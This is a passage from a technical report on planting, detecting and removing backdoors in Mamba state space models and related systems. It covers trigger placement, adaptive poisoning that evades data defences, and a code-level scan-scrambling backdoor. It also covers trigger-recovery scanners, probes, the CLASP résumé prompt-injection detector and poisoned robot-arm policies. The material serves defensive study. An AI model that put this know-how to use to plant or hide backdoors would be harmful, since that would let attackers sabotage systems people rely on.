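The first step always weakened or removed the original backdoor when the defender's trigger was of the same type as the attacker's, such as when both were place names. But a defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger may choose a different type. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a model that had returned to normal behaviour, so a low attack success rate doesn't show that the backdoor is completely gone. These traces alone don't show whether further training could bring the backdoor back.

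### Where a backdoor could sit in a Mamba block

Liu and colleagues cautioned that their defence might not apply to recurrent networks. A Mamba block has more kinds of parts to check than their convolutional layers. It has a short convolution, projections that set Δ, B and C, large linear projections at its input and output, and a gate that multiplies the scan's result before the output projection.

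A backdoor could use any of several parts of a Mamba block. The convolution could detect a compact trigger, the Δ projection could give it a large step size, B could write it into a rarely used entry of the state, and C could read it out later. The gate could let this signal through only in certain contexts. Nobody appears to have established which of these parts a planted backdoor actually uses.

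Pruning would work best if training reserved one number in the model's state for the trigger. That number would stay near zero on clean inputs, much like an inactive neuron. *PerfMamba* (2025) describes a way to make Mamba faster by finding and removing the least active state numbers, and a defender could try the same method against a backdoor. The method would miss a backdoor that stores its trigger in a number the ordinary task also uses.

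To prune a state number, the defender should remove its B or C contribution rather than set its entry of A to zero. Setting that entry to zero makes Ā = exp(Δ × 0) = 1, so the number's old value never decays. If a trigger used that number, the pruning would preserve whatever the trigger stored in it. *SparseSSM* (2025) notes more generally that earlier pruning methods don't carry over to A because of the recurrence and the way Mamba converts A into Ā.

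The Δ projections tolerate less pruning than other parts of the model. According to *Efficient Unstructured Pruning of Mamba State-Space Models for Resource-Constrained Environments* (2025), performance suffers once pruning removes more than 60% of the parameters behind the selection mechanism, compared with 80% to 85% for the large linear projections. A defender could therefore remove less of a backdoor from the Δ projections before damaging the model. The large projections have more redundancy, but that also gives an attacker more spare capacity.

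Fine-tuning might not change the Δ projections much either, because their gradient shrinks along with the step size Δ. When Δ is 0.001, only about a thousandth of the gradient reaches them, although AdamW can partly compensate.

Common fine-tuning shortcuts don't train the projections for Δ, B and C. LoRA, for example, freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of State Space Models* (2024) reports that on Mamba it works better on the linear projections than on the state space parts, which gives developers a good reason not to apply it to the latter. *State-offset Tuning* (2025) includes a version that trains only 0.01% as many parameters as the model has. If the backdoor is in the projections for Δ, B and C, these methods leave its weights intact. They could still disrupt it by changing the inputs to those projections, but developers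 shouldn't rely on them to remove it.

### Finding and editing associations in Mamba

Removal would be easier if a defender could find the weights that link the trigger to the response. Research on where models store facts suggests that this is sometimes possible. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) ran a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model on a prompt about one person, then on a prompt about another. They copied internal values from the first run into the second and measured how far this restored the first answer. Across 400 facts, the values with the largest effect were in the early and middle layers at the last token of the person's name, and in later layers at the end of the prompt. Similar transformers show the same pattern, though the roles of individual components were harder to separate in Mamba.

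The researchers then changed facts by editing a single weight matrix. If the matrix W receives the vector k when the model reads a name, and the editor wants it to output v, the simplest edit is

W_new = W + (v − W k) kᵀ / (kᵀ k)

This gives W_new k = v and leaves the output unchanged for any input at right angles to k. ROME refines this idea to protect other facts. In tests of ROME on 2,000 facts, edits to the input, gate and output projections worked across a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the output projection worked best. The experiments didn't include edits to the short convolution or to the projections for Δ, B and C.

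A defender could use the same edit to replace the attacker's response with a harmless one, but only if they knew the trigger, because without it they have no k. Editing could help an attacker more, since Huang and colleagues describe earlier work, not on Mamba, in which backdoors planted by editing survived later fine-tuning.

More recent work suggests that a backdoor may not have a single identifiable location. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) looked for the parts of Mamba whose step sizes react strongly to boundary tokens, such as the start of a text. In the original Mamba, switching off the channels they found had the expected effect. In Mamba-2, switching off a second set of heads, which shared only 13 of 254 with the first, had at least as large an effect. So a defender could remove every head that looks suspicious and still leave others that do the same job.

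The step sizes (Δ) were also a poor guide to where to intervene. Altering the input-dependent Δ of the selected Mamba-2 heads changed the model's loss by at most 0.16 nats (a unit of prediction error), while suppressing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. A backdoor might therefore show up in Δ and still work after a defender resets Δ.

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) found a similar problem in a hybrid image model. They replaced the output of one block at a time with its mean, which lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points, depending on model size. A scrambled change of the same size did almost as much damage, so the drop mostly reflected where the block was, not what it computed. But removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added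 together. Testing blocks one by one would therefore be a bad way to decide which ones a defender can safely prune.

One of their results suggests a defence specific to Mamba. When they stopped Δ, B and C from responding to the image in all Mamba blocks, the model lost 20% to 32% of what those blocks contributed, and most of that loss came from B and C. The step size, Δ, mostly followed a fixed pattern across positions. A defender could therefore fix Δ at its average for each position, apparently with little loss of clean accuracy. This would block any backdoor that needs the trigger to change Δ. Nobody has tested this against a backdoor, and a trigger could still enter the state through the token itself or through B.

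### The few tests on state space models

No published study appears to have tested pruning, distillation or trigger unlearning on a backdoored state space model. Wu and Zhang tested their attack on Vim only against defences that alter the image. The attack's success rate stayed above 98% when they dropped patches, shuffled them or compressed the image. Lee and colleagues found that dropping a fifth of the patches cut the success rate from 99% to 39% for their corner-patch trigger, but only from 98% to 94% for their repeated-pixel trigger. Altering the image can disrupt a trigger, but it doesn't remove the backdoor from the model's weights.

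Deshmukh and colleagues ran what seems to be the only retraining test. Using CIFAR-10, they either fine-tuned VMamba models that had been attacked on ImageNet or trained the same architecture from scratch. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean and triggered images. BadScan is their own code-level attack.

| Attack | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, triggered | From scratch, clean | From scratch, triggered |
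|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 80.1 | 78.4 | 93.8 | 93.6 |
| Warping | 80.5 | 82.8 | 93.4 | 93.8 |
| Reflection | 81.2 | 67.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| BadScan | 91.1 | 9.3 | 94.0 | 15.0 |

They conclude that both kinds of retraining fully removed the first three backdoors, but their test doesn't establish this for fine-tuning. The reflection trigger still lowered the model's accuracy by 13 percentage points. CIFAR-10 also has different classes from ImageNet, so the attacker's target class no longer existed after fine-tuning. The part of the network that detects the trigger could therefore have survived without the test revealing it. Training from scratch avoids this problem but discards everything the user wanted from the pretrained model.

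A better test would be to fine-tune three copies of a backdoored Vim on clean images from the same classes, updating all weights in the first, only the large projections in the second, and only the convolution and the projections for Δ, B and C in the third. If the backdoor survived only in the second copy, it would probably be in the parts that were frozen there. The experimenter could check this by replacing those parts with the ones from a clean model fine-tuned from the same starting weights.

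### A backdoor in the model's code

BadScan, in the last row of the table, shows why it matters what the attacker changed. Its modified VMamba code checks two fixed places in each image for a hidden pattern. If it finds the pattern, it replaces the normal scan with one that picks patches at random, sometimes repeating them. One variant also drops a fifth of the patches. The model then receives a jumbled image, and its accuracy on triggered ImageNet images falls to 6%. The attacker can make the model fail but can't choose which wrong answer it gives.

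The user can train the model honestly on trusted data and still end up with the backdoor. This isn't data poisoning, because every training image and label can be correct. It also isn't what Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning, because the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the training procedure.

Retraining can't remove the backdoor because its switch has no trainable weights. Pruning neurons or editing facts would leave the switch in place for the same reason. The switch scrambles the scan only when it detects the trigger, so retraining on clean images never runs the scrambled scan and produces no gradient that could correct it.

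Deshmukh and colleagues suggest searching for safer architectures or designing networks that depend less on particular weights. Code review seems a more direct remedy. An ordinary VMamba has no branch that swaps the scan after inspecting pixels, so a reviewer who reads the scan code should be able to spot one. The user can also load the weights into a trusted copy of the program, which removes this backdoor completely without retraining. Both the review and the trusted copy must cover the compiled code that runs the scan on the GPU, since an attacker could put the branch there and leave the readable model definition untouched.

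## Detecting poisoned data, triggers and backdoored models

A backdoor in a model's weights is spread over millions of numbers, so a defender has to look for its effects rather than find it by reading, as they can with a backdoor in a program's code. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned language models, emphasises that where a defender can look depends on their access. A company that trains its own model can examine the training data, but someone who downloads an open model usually can't. Even if they could, the attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples.

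### Training data

The classic test of a training set is the spectral signature, which Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) introduced in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data. Then, for each class in turn, they:

1. run every training image with that label through the model and record its features, meaning the activations of a late layer;
2. subtract the average features of the class;
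3. find the direction in which the features vary most;
4. score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction;
5. remove the images with the highest scores.

Finally, the method retrains the network from scratch on the remaining images. It relies on the network amplifying the trigger, because only the trigger links a mislabelled image to its assigned class. This amplification separates poisoned images from clean ones.

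Suppose 5% of the images in a class are poisoned and each image has two features. The first is 0 for clean images and 10 for poisoned ones, and the second is +1 or −1 at random for both. The first feature has a variance of 4.75 and the second a variance of 1, so the method uses the first, and a poisoned image scores 90 while a clean one scores 0.25. If the trigger moved the first feature only to 3, its variance would be 0.43. The method would then use the second feature, and the scores would be unrelated to the poison.

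Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups separate if the squared distance between their average features is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. To meet this condition, the averages must be about 11σ apart at 5% poison, 24σ at 1%, and 1,900σ at 0.00016%, the share of the text that Souly and colleagues poisoned for their largest model. The groups can separate at smaller distances (a gap of 4.6 is enough in the example), but the condition shows why rare poison is harder to find.

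On CIFAR-10, adding 250 poisoned images to a class with 5,000 clean ones gave the attack a success rate of around 90%. After the removal step and retraining, the network gave triggered images the attacker's label at most one percentage point more often than a clean network did. The same calculation failed on raw pixels, so the defender needs features from a network that has learned the backdoor.

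Activation clustering uses the same kind of features but divides each class into two groups and checks whether the split looks suspicious. Two later methods, SCAn and SPECTRE, refine the statistics. All four methods depend on poisoned and clean examples forming separate groups in feature space. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* had already reported a case in 2019 where this separation failed. In its tests on pairs of classes, spectral signatures flagged 135 images in a class of 800 with 100 poisoned ones, but for most pairs none of the flagged images was poisoned.

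Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, set out to break the assumption using only poisoned data. They add the trigger to two groups of images, give one group the attacker's label and leave the correct labels on the other. A network that responded to the trigger alone would misclassify the second group, so the network has to combine the trigger with ordinary features. As a result, the poisoned images are no longer separate from the clean ones. The second group also weakens the backdoor, so they compensate by training with weaker, varied versions of the trigger and using the full version at test time.

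They poisoned CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled images per attack and trained a small convolutional network. The table gives the percentage of those images that each defence removed:

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.0 | 100 | 99.1 | 100 |
| Blended image | 53.8 | 0 | 0 | 96.4 |
| Sample-specific noise | 63.5 | 0 | 91.8 | 100 |
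| Adaptive blended image | 13.3 | 0 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Adaptive patch | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After SPECTRE had cleaned the data, the two adaptive attacks still succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time. But they became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images instead of 150. When Qi and colleagues used the true labels to draw the best dividing line between clean and poisoned images, some difference remained, so a better defence might find it.

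Removing most of the poisoned data doesn't always disable the backdoor. Against an older attack whose trigger changes with the image, spectral signatures left about 18 of the 150 poisoned images in the training data, and the retrained network's backdoor still worked 72.4% of the time. Against sample-specific noise, the same method left about 55, but the success rate fell to 1.1%. The number of poisoned images needed to keep a backdoor working evidently depends on the trigger.

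All these methods should run unchanged on Mamba, because they need only one feature vector per example. This could be the class token after a late block for Vim, and the average over positions for VMamba. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Lee and colleagues trained Vim on CIFAR-10 with both adaptive attacks, which succeeded 90.3% and 93.5% of the time, but they did not measure separation. Computing those models' features would be a simple next step.

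The selective scan probably doesn't make separation much weaker at the readout, because enough of the trigger has to arrive there to change the answer. Wu and Zhang's hidden-state loss is a bigger problem. It pulls triggered images towards the average of the target class, which shrinks the gap these methods rely on. Their attacker controls training and needn't hand over any poisoned data, but a defender who compared the hidden states of incoming images with those of clean ones would have the same difficulty.

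### Inputs

A defender without the training data can still check each input as it arrives. STRIP (Gao et al., 2019) blends the input with several clean images and measures how uncertain the predictions are. A normal classifier is uncertain about a blend of a dog and a ship. If the dog picture carries a trigger that survives the blending, a backdoored classifier keeps predicting the attacker's class with high confidence. Entropy measures this uncertainty, and with four classes it ranges from 0 bits for complete confidence to 2 bits for an even split. The defender averages the entropy across the blends and flags inputs with an unusually low average.

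STRIP needs only the model's outputs, so it would also run on Mamba unchanged. It could behave differently on Mamba because blending inputs changes every token and therefore every step size. A trigger patch's effect might fade faster in the blended input than in the original, and STRIP would then miss the trigger.

Other tests damage the input. Patch dropping deletes some patches at random, and patch shuffling rearranges them. The table shows how often triggered images still got the attacker's class from Vim, in per cent:

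| Trigger | No processing | Patches dropped | Patches shuffled | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 99.2 | 38.8 | 80.8 | – |
| Blended picture | 86.4 | 36.6 | 47.7 | – |
| Pixels in every patch | 97.9 | 94.1 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| Frequency pattern with hidden-state loss | 99.98 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 98.5 |

Lee and colleagues obtained the figures for the first three triggers on the full ImageNet dataset, except for the JPEG result, which comes from Wu and Zhang. The last row is Wu and Zhang's own attack, tested on 100 classes. They present the last two rows as a comparison on those classes, but most of their figures for the repeated pixels again match the full-ImageNet results, so the small differences between the two rows mean little.

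The drop to 38.8% for the corner patch is surprisingly large. If the trigger fits into one patch, deleting a fifth of the patches would remove it only a fifth of the time, so success should have fallen to about 79%. The trigger may have covered several patches, or Lee and colleagues may have trained Vim on the processed images. They introduce the idea as perturbing patches before training, and clean accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.1% with dropping, which would be odd if they had deleted patches only at test time. If they did use dropping in training, the result is weaker evidence about filtering inputs to a finished model.

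These are also success rates after processing, not detection rates. To detect a trigger, the defender would have to compare predictions before and after processing. A corner patch would be detectable because the predicted class changes when the patch is removed, whereas a trigger that covers the whole image would be detectable because the class stays the same. Shuffling lowered Vim's clean accuracy from about 77% to 66%, while the frequency pattern kept working on 99.85% of images, so a class that survives shuffling too reliably is suspicious. If every shuffle were an independent trial, about 4% of clean images would keep their class through 20 shuffles, compared with 97% of triggered ones. Easy clean images would survive more often, and nobody has tested the idea on Vim, but the published figures suggest that a trigger can survive processing and still be detectable.

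Wu and Zhang say their trigger survived JPEG compression because it mostly uses low and middle frequencies, which compression preserves. This can't be the whole explanation, since the repeated single pixels are very fine detail and survived almost as well. The compression may have been mild, but Wu and Zhang don't report the quality setting.

General-purpose filters are poor at finding triggers in text. *Token by Token, Compromised*, a 2026 paper on models that generate both text and images, tested ready-made prompt scanners on 100 triggered prompts for each trigger. A gibberish scanner caught 70% of prompts with lookalike characters but only 4% to 6% of those with an inserted word. Such a scanner has nothing to detect when the trigger is an ordinary word in an ordinary sentence, regardless of which model receives the prompt.

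### Reconstructing triggers from the model

Neural Cleanse can detect a backdoored model before any trigger appears. It searches for the smallest input change that makes the model predict each class, and flags a class if that change is unusually small. Defenders also use this search for unlearning.

The search follows gradients from the output back to the image, which also exist in Mamba. But in a scan they shrink with retention, so the search may find a change close to the readout even if the real trigger is far away. The CIFAR-10 tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that a clean model with a class token at the end could also produce false alarms, because changing a few late pixels strongly affects its output. Comparing classes should help, since recency bias would make the change small for every class, while a backdoor would make it small for only one.

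In language models, the number of possible triggers makes this kind of search impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^22 sequences of five. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gets round this by making the model leak its own poisoned data:

1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and generate 510 continuations with different settings. Many of them reproduce training examples, including the trigger.
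2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of a few generic prompts and rank them by three signs of a trigger: the prompt's tokens pay little attention to the candidate, the output becomes more predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers.

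The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five backdoored models it missed, it had ranked a piece of the planted response above the trigger. It also found five of six models that write insecure code after the trigger. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

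The main weakness is the leak. For the fixed sentence, Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned on about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned, which gives a model every opportunity to memorise the trigger. It's much less clear that a model would reproduce 250 poisoned documents from its pretraining. Triggers based on meaning are also harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs had anything to do with it, and that one wouldn't have activated the backdoor. (These outputs were short, and the test didn't use the scanner's full range of settings.)

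A model can also be poisoned without any trigger string. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, planted biased content that appears whenever the model does a particular task, such as writing a short verse. Methods that reconstruct a trigger don't directly apply, because there is no trigger to recover. Sun and colleagues' method instead compares the fine-tuned model with its base model to find the tasks on which the predicted next tokens differ most, then looks for phrases that recur only in the fine-tuned model's answers.

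That method would run unchanged on a Mamba language model if the defender has the base model. Sun and colleagues found that access to attention or hidden states didn't make it easier to locate the poisoned task. The method wouldn't find a backdoor with a rare trigger, because the answers to ordinary prompts would look normal.

### Can Mamba supply an attention map?

Of the methods described so far, only Microsoft's scanner uses attention, and only in its third step. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the scanner as suitable for most "causal (GPT-like) language models". Mamba language models are causal, but all the models tested were transformers. A pure Mamba model has no attention weights for the third step to use.

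The method may not need attention scores. In the fixed-sentence test, the attention term has a weight of 0.2, compared with 0.6 for predictability and 0.2 for the change in the usual answer. In the code test, attention has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each. These weights exaggerate attention's influence because the terms are on different scales. Each prompt token's attention sums to 1, so its average attention to the tokens of a five-token candidate can't exceed 0.2. By the published formula, the attention term can change the loss by at most 0.04 in the fixed-sentence test, as much as a change of 0.07 nats in the output's entropy. In the code test, the limit is 0.12, equivalent to 0.6 nats, which could affect the ranking.

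Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report results without the attention term. Dropping that term would be the obvious first experiment on Mamba, at least for backdoors with a fixed output. Inducing the leak could be a bigger obstacle, because a Mamba model not tuned for conversation has no formatting markers to prompt it with.

If the term does turn out to matter, the scan can supply something similar. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unroll the state update into a table of scores between pairs of tokens. For one channel, the score that token t gives to an earlier token s is

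score(t, s) = C_t Ā_t Ā_(t−1) … Ā_(s+1) B̄_s

In the three-token example from the start of the report, with C = 1, the third token's scores are 0.025 for the first token, 0.0005 for the second and 0.95 for itself. Multiplying these scores by the token values 8, 2 and 1 and adding the results gives the final state of 1.15 again.

This formula describes what the scan computes, but its scores can't directly replace attention weights. They can be negative and don't add up to 1. Each channel also has its own table of scores, so a single block of the smallest Vim has 768 tables, counting both directions. The formula leaves out the short convolution, the gate and the skip connection, and a trigger can pass through these too. *A Unified Implicit Attention Formulation for Gated-Linear Recurrent Sequence Models* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) adds the convolution and the gate.

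A backdoor might also look different in Mamba. The scanner places the candidate before the prompt and looks for prompt tokens that attend to it only weakly. In Mamba, attention scores fall with distance for any candidate, so a long prompt would make harmless strings look suspicious. Mamba's state has to retain a real trigger until the response, so unusually high retention might be a better sign. The pattern also varies among transformers. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in backdoored BERT models, an older type of transformer, attention concentrates on the trigger tokens. A defender would have to learn what a backdoor looks like in Mamba's hidden attention by studying Mamba models with known backdoors, and nobody appears to have done this.

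In a hybrid model such as Jamba, the scanner could inspect the ordinary attention layers. It would miss whatever the Mamba layers do with the trigger, but the other two terms would still reflect the trigger's effect on the output.

### Probes on activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes linear probes that detected when a backdoored language model was about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Some probes were built from generic pairs of contrasting statements that contained no information about the trigger.

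The activations change only when the trigger is present, so a defender can use the probe to detect triggers while a model is in use, but not to check a downloaded model for a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly object to scanning models with probes because the defender would need prompts that activate the backdoor.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined backdoors that switch a language model from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders to break activations down into many separate features, some of which distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But some of the features that did this had no effect on the response, so removing a feature that is good for detection won't necessarily disable the backdoor.

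Probes don't need attention maps, so they can be applied to the output of any Mamba block. They can also be applied to the hidden state, which might still contain traces of a trigger that the current block output doesn't show. A probe on the state could therefore detect a delayed backdoor before it changes the model's behavior. This is only a prediction, because there is no backdoored Mamba language model to test it on.

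### CLASP and monitoring the hidden state

The closest thing to a tested probe on Mamba is *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026), a defence against the memory-erasing phrases from earlier sections. It runs each document through a Mamba model before another language model reads it, and uses the outputs of the Mamba model's blocks to classify every token as malicious or harmless. These outputs often jump in size when the model reads one of the phrases.

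Their data consisted of 2,483 résumés, since an applicant might want to manipulate a model that screens candidates. They made three versions of each: the original, a copy with one or two attack phrases, and a copy with harmless phrases in the same places. The harmless copies stop the classifier from just learning where text tends to be inserted. They used 15 phrases of each kind, and the full dataset had about 9.5 million tokens. For each token, they calculated 409 numbers from 26 of the model's 64 blocks, then trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on the 200 most useful.

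The table gives document-level results in per cent. Precision is the share of flagged résumés that contain an attack, recall is the share of attacks found, and F1 combines the two.

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same phrases, new résumés | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| One phrase left out of training (average) | 97.7 | 96.3 | 96.9 |
| First group of similar phrases left out | 95.2 | 93.5 | 94.3 |
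| Second group left out | 97.9 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| Third group left out | 81.8 | 82.6 | 82.2 |

For single tokens, the F1 score was 95.9% with familiar phrases and averaged 79.2% when a whole group was missing. The document scores are somewhat optimistic because each uses the threshold that works best for that test, and a defender can't choose a threshold to suit an unseen attack.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are, and a third of the documents in this study contained one. The figures for the third group imply that the classifier flags about 9% of clean résumés. If only one résumé in a hundred contained an attack, about 11 of every 12 flagged résumés would be clean. With familiar phrases, the false-alarm rate is about 0.4%, so most flagged résumés would still contain attacks at the same attack rate. Le Mercier and colleagues recommend human review, partly because semicolons and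 the pronoun "I" often cause false alarms and may be linked to an applicant's background or writing style. They tested only résumés, and did not test attackers who know about the detector.

CLASP does not detect trained backdoors, and its design makes it unlikely to, because its features come from a separate, clean Mamba model. That model has not learned the trigger, so a word that activates a backdoor in the downstream model would look like any other word. To adapt the method, a defender would need the suspect model's own block outputs, plus examples of triggered inputs or at least a clean model for comparison.

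Parmar proposes monitoring the hidden state directly and lists "state anomaly detection" among the defences for state space models. A related measure, state integrity violation, is the fraction of steps at which the state differs by more than a set amount from the state the model would have had on the clean input. In a pilot on a small stand-in model, targeted changes to a genetic sequence gave a value of 0.519 and random changes gave 0.086. Calculating this measure requires the clean input, which a defender monitoring a live model doesn't have. The proposal also hasn't been tested against a planted backdoor.

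Without a clean reference, the monitor could look for sudden changes in the state, but these are normal in Mamba. In the three-token example, the state moves by 4.00, 0.02 and 2.83 because the step sizes differ. A faint trigger in every patch might never cause a noticeable jump. Long sequences also produce more false alarms. At a rate of one per thousand steps, a sequence of 50,000 steps would produce 50.

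Yang and colleagues saw lasting shifts in a few state entries of their backdoored LSTM agent. This suggests that a monitor could look more specifically for entries that rarely change but keep their new value when they do. The protected entry that a long-delayed backdoor needs in Mamba would fit this description, but so might an entry that stores something useful, such as the language of a document.

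### A theoretical limit on detection

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions, so better detectors won't necessarily solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two constructions in which the attacker trains the model and delivers it to a customer with a realistic amount of computing time.

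The first uses digital signatures. The attacker has a secret key for signing messages, and the model checks each input for a message and valid signature hidden in its fine details. If it contains them, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise, it behaves like the original model. A customer who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference, and the method assumes that nobody can do this in a reasonable time. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the customer make new ones.

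An untrusted trainer can give any classifier, including a Mamba model, a backdoor that activates only when the input carries a valid digital signature, so testing inputs and outputs can't certify that the model is clean. Someone who inspects the weights or code might still notice the signature check, even though they couldn't produce a trigger.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can see every weight and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower kind of model. The network's first layer consists of random features, and training changes only the final layer. The attacker draws the "random" features from a distribution with a secret direction in it, then trains honestly on clean data. Adding the secret direction to an input changes the answer. Telling these features from truly random ones would require solving a problem related to learning with errors,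 which cryptographers believe is hard.

No one has extended this second result to a fully trained Mamba or transformer. Neither construction covers an attacker who only contributes poisoned examples. Ordinary training doesn't use cryptography to hide what the model learns, so the theorems are consistent with the fact that spectral signatures and Microsoft's scanner can find some backdoors.

Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest a way to make a model safer without first detecting a backdoor. The user adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers, which can cancel a backdoor that depends on exact details of the input. The method's guarantee holds only if the correct answer changes smoothly as the input changes, and noise strong enough to disrupt a trigger usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

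## Safeguards and legal duties in safety-critical uses

No detector can certify a model as clean, so anyone who uses a model where errors could injure people also needs safeguards that work even if nobody finds the backdoor. For state space models, the urgency depends on where people already use them. In late 2026, the clearest examples of such use are general-purpose language models.

### Where state space models are in use

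NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a hybrid model with Mamba layers and 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active at a time. NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens and extended its context to a million tokens. In the model's documentation, NVIDIA (2026) recommends it for software agents, very large documents and "high-stakes analytical workloads". NVIDIA released a smaller relative in August. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and NeMo Switchyard* (Briski, 2026) presents it as a 30-billion-parameter model for specialised tasks within larger groups of agents. On its download page, NVIDIA tags it "nemotron_h", the name of the hybrid design, so it presumably contains Mamba layers too.

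The evidence for specialised uses is much weaker. Parmar writes that state space models are already deployed in genomics, patient monitoring and the analysis of security logs, but supports the genomics claim with a research model, HyenaDNA. The paper's hospital and security centre are scenarios, and Parmar names no product for either.

| Use | Example | Architecture | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
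| General language | Nemotron 3 Ultra, Jamba | Hybrid | Available to developers |
| General language | Granite 4.0 | Hybrid | Available, but its successor is a transformer |
| Image recognition, surgical video | Vim, VMamba, SurgicalMamba | State space | Research |
| Genomics | HyenaDNA | State space, in Parmar's classification | Research |
| Patient monitoring, security logs | Parmar's scenarios | Mamba | Hypothetical |
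| Robots, industrial vehicles | GR00T 2, Alpamayo 2 Edge | Not described as Mamba | Announced products |

The last row comes from an announcement on 1 December 2026, in which NVIDIA also promised a "new architecture" for Nemotron 4 in early 2027.

A model family can also change its architecture between versions. Soule and Bergmann's *IBM Granite 4.0* introduced a hybrid that needs much less memory than a conventional language model. DataNorth's *IBM Releases Granite 4.1* (2026) reports that the next version went back to a plain transformer, and that its 8-billion-parameter model matches or beats the older 32-billion-parameter hybrid. A safety assessment that relies on how the model stores earlier input therefore has to start again with each version. A new version can also switch from a transformer to a state space model, so a hospital that uses a general model to summarise patient records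 may acquire a state space model without anyone choosing one.

### Ways in

Attackers need the least access when they poison public data. In much smaller transformers, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. That many would make up about one part in 50 million of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training text, though nobody has tested whether so few would work on a hybrid of that size. Parmar also lists genome databases as a target. Robotics developers share recordings of robots at work, often made by volunteers in homes and small laboratories.

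Most developers download a large model's weights and fine-tune them, or pay someone else to do it, rather than train from scratch, so they inherit whatever earlier parties put in. Parmar suggests that an attacker could also tamper with the starting values of the state matrix A that a software library supplies. This would be easy to check in Mamba, because the standard starting values are known.

Model repositories can contain code as well as weights. NVIDIA publishes Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in the safetensors format, which stores only numbers and some labels, so opening the file can't run code. The format doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights. Some repositories also include the Python code that defines the model, which the user's software runs if the user allows it. New architectures are more likely to need this code because standard libraries may not support them yet. The code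 could contain a backdoor like the one in VMamba.

### Poisoned robots

Two studies from 2026 show that poisoned data can disable a real robot arm. Both used vision-language-action models that were not based on Mamba. These models receive camera images, a written instruction and the arm's joint positions, and return movements.

In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained a model to pick up a Lego brick and place it on a black square. They started with 320 clean recordings of 15 seconds each and added zero, one or three poisoned ones. In each poisoned recording, they put a trigger word in the instruction and replaced the correct movements with a single fixed position.

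With three poisoned recordings, the robot failed all 90 attempts in which the instruction contained the trigger, and moved to the fixed position instead. With one poisoned recording, it succeeded in 6.7% of attempts with the trigger. Without the trigger, all three models succeeded in about half of their attempts. But the trigger word also reduced the success rate of the model trained on clean data, to 27.8%. The single poisoned recording therefore lowered the success rate from 27.8% to 6.7%, not from 50%. The arm of the robot trained with that one recording still moved almost normally, so an observer would probably have thought it was clumsy and not suspected sabotage.

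The evidence that the attack leaves normal performance intact is weaker. Each model made only 30 attempts without the trigger, which gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and there was only one model per poisoning level. The attack stopped the robot from working, but Bühler and Schutera did not try to make the robot perform a different, possibly dangerous, task.

They estimate that an attacker would need about 230 poisoned recordings to reach the same 1% share of a community collection with 22,900 recordings. This assumes that the attack's success depends on the share of recordings that are poisoned. If it depends more on the number, as it did for language models, far fewer might be enough. They don't settle which matters more.

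Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, used the robot arm's starting position as the trigger. (The "state" in the title refers to the joint angles, not a hidden state.) They looked for a shift small enough to seem natural but large enough for a model to learn, then poisoned the fine-tuning data. Across five models and five tasks, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, and it withstood fine-pruning and image compression. Any failed task counted as a success for the attacker, so the success rate is most informative for tasks the robot normally completes.

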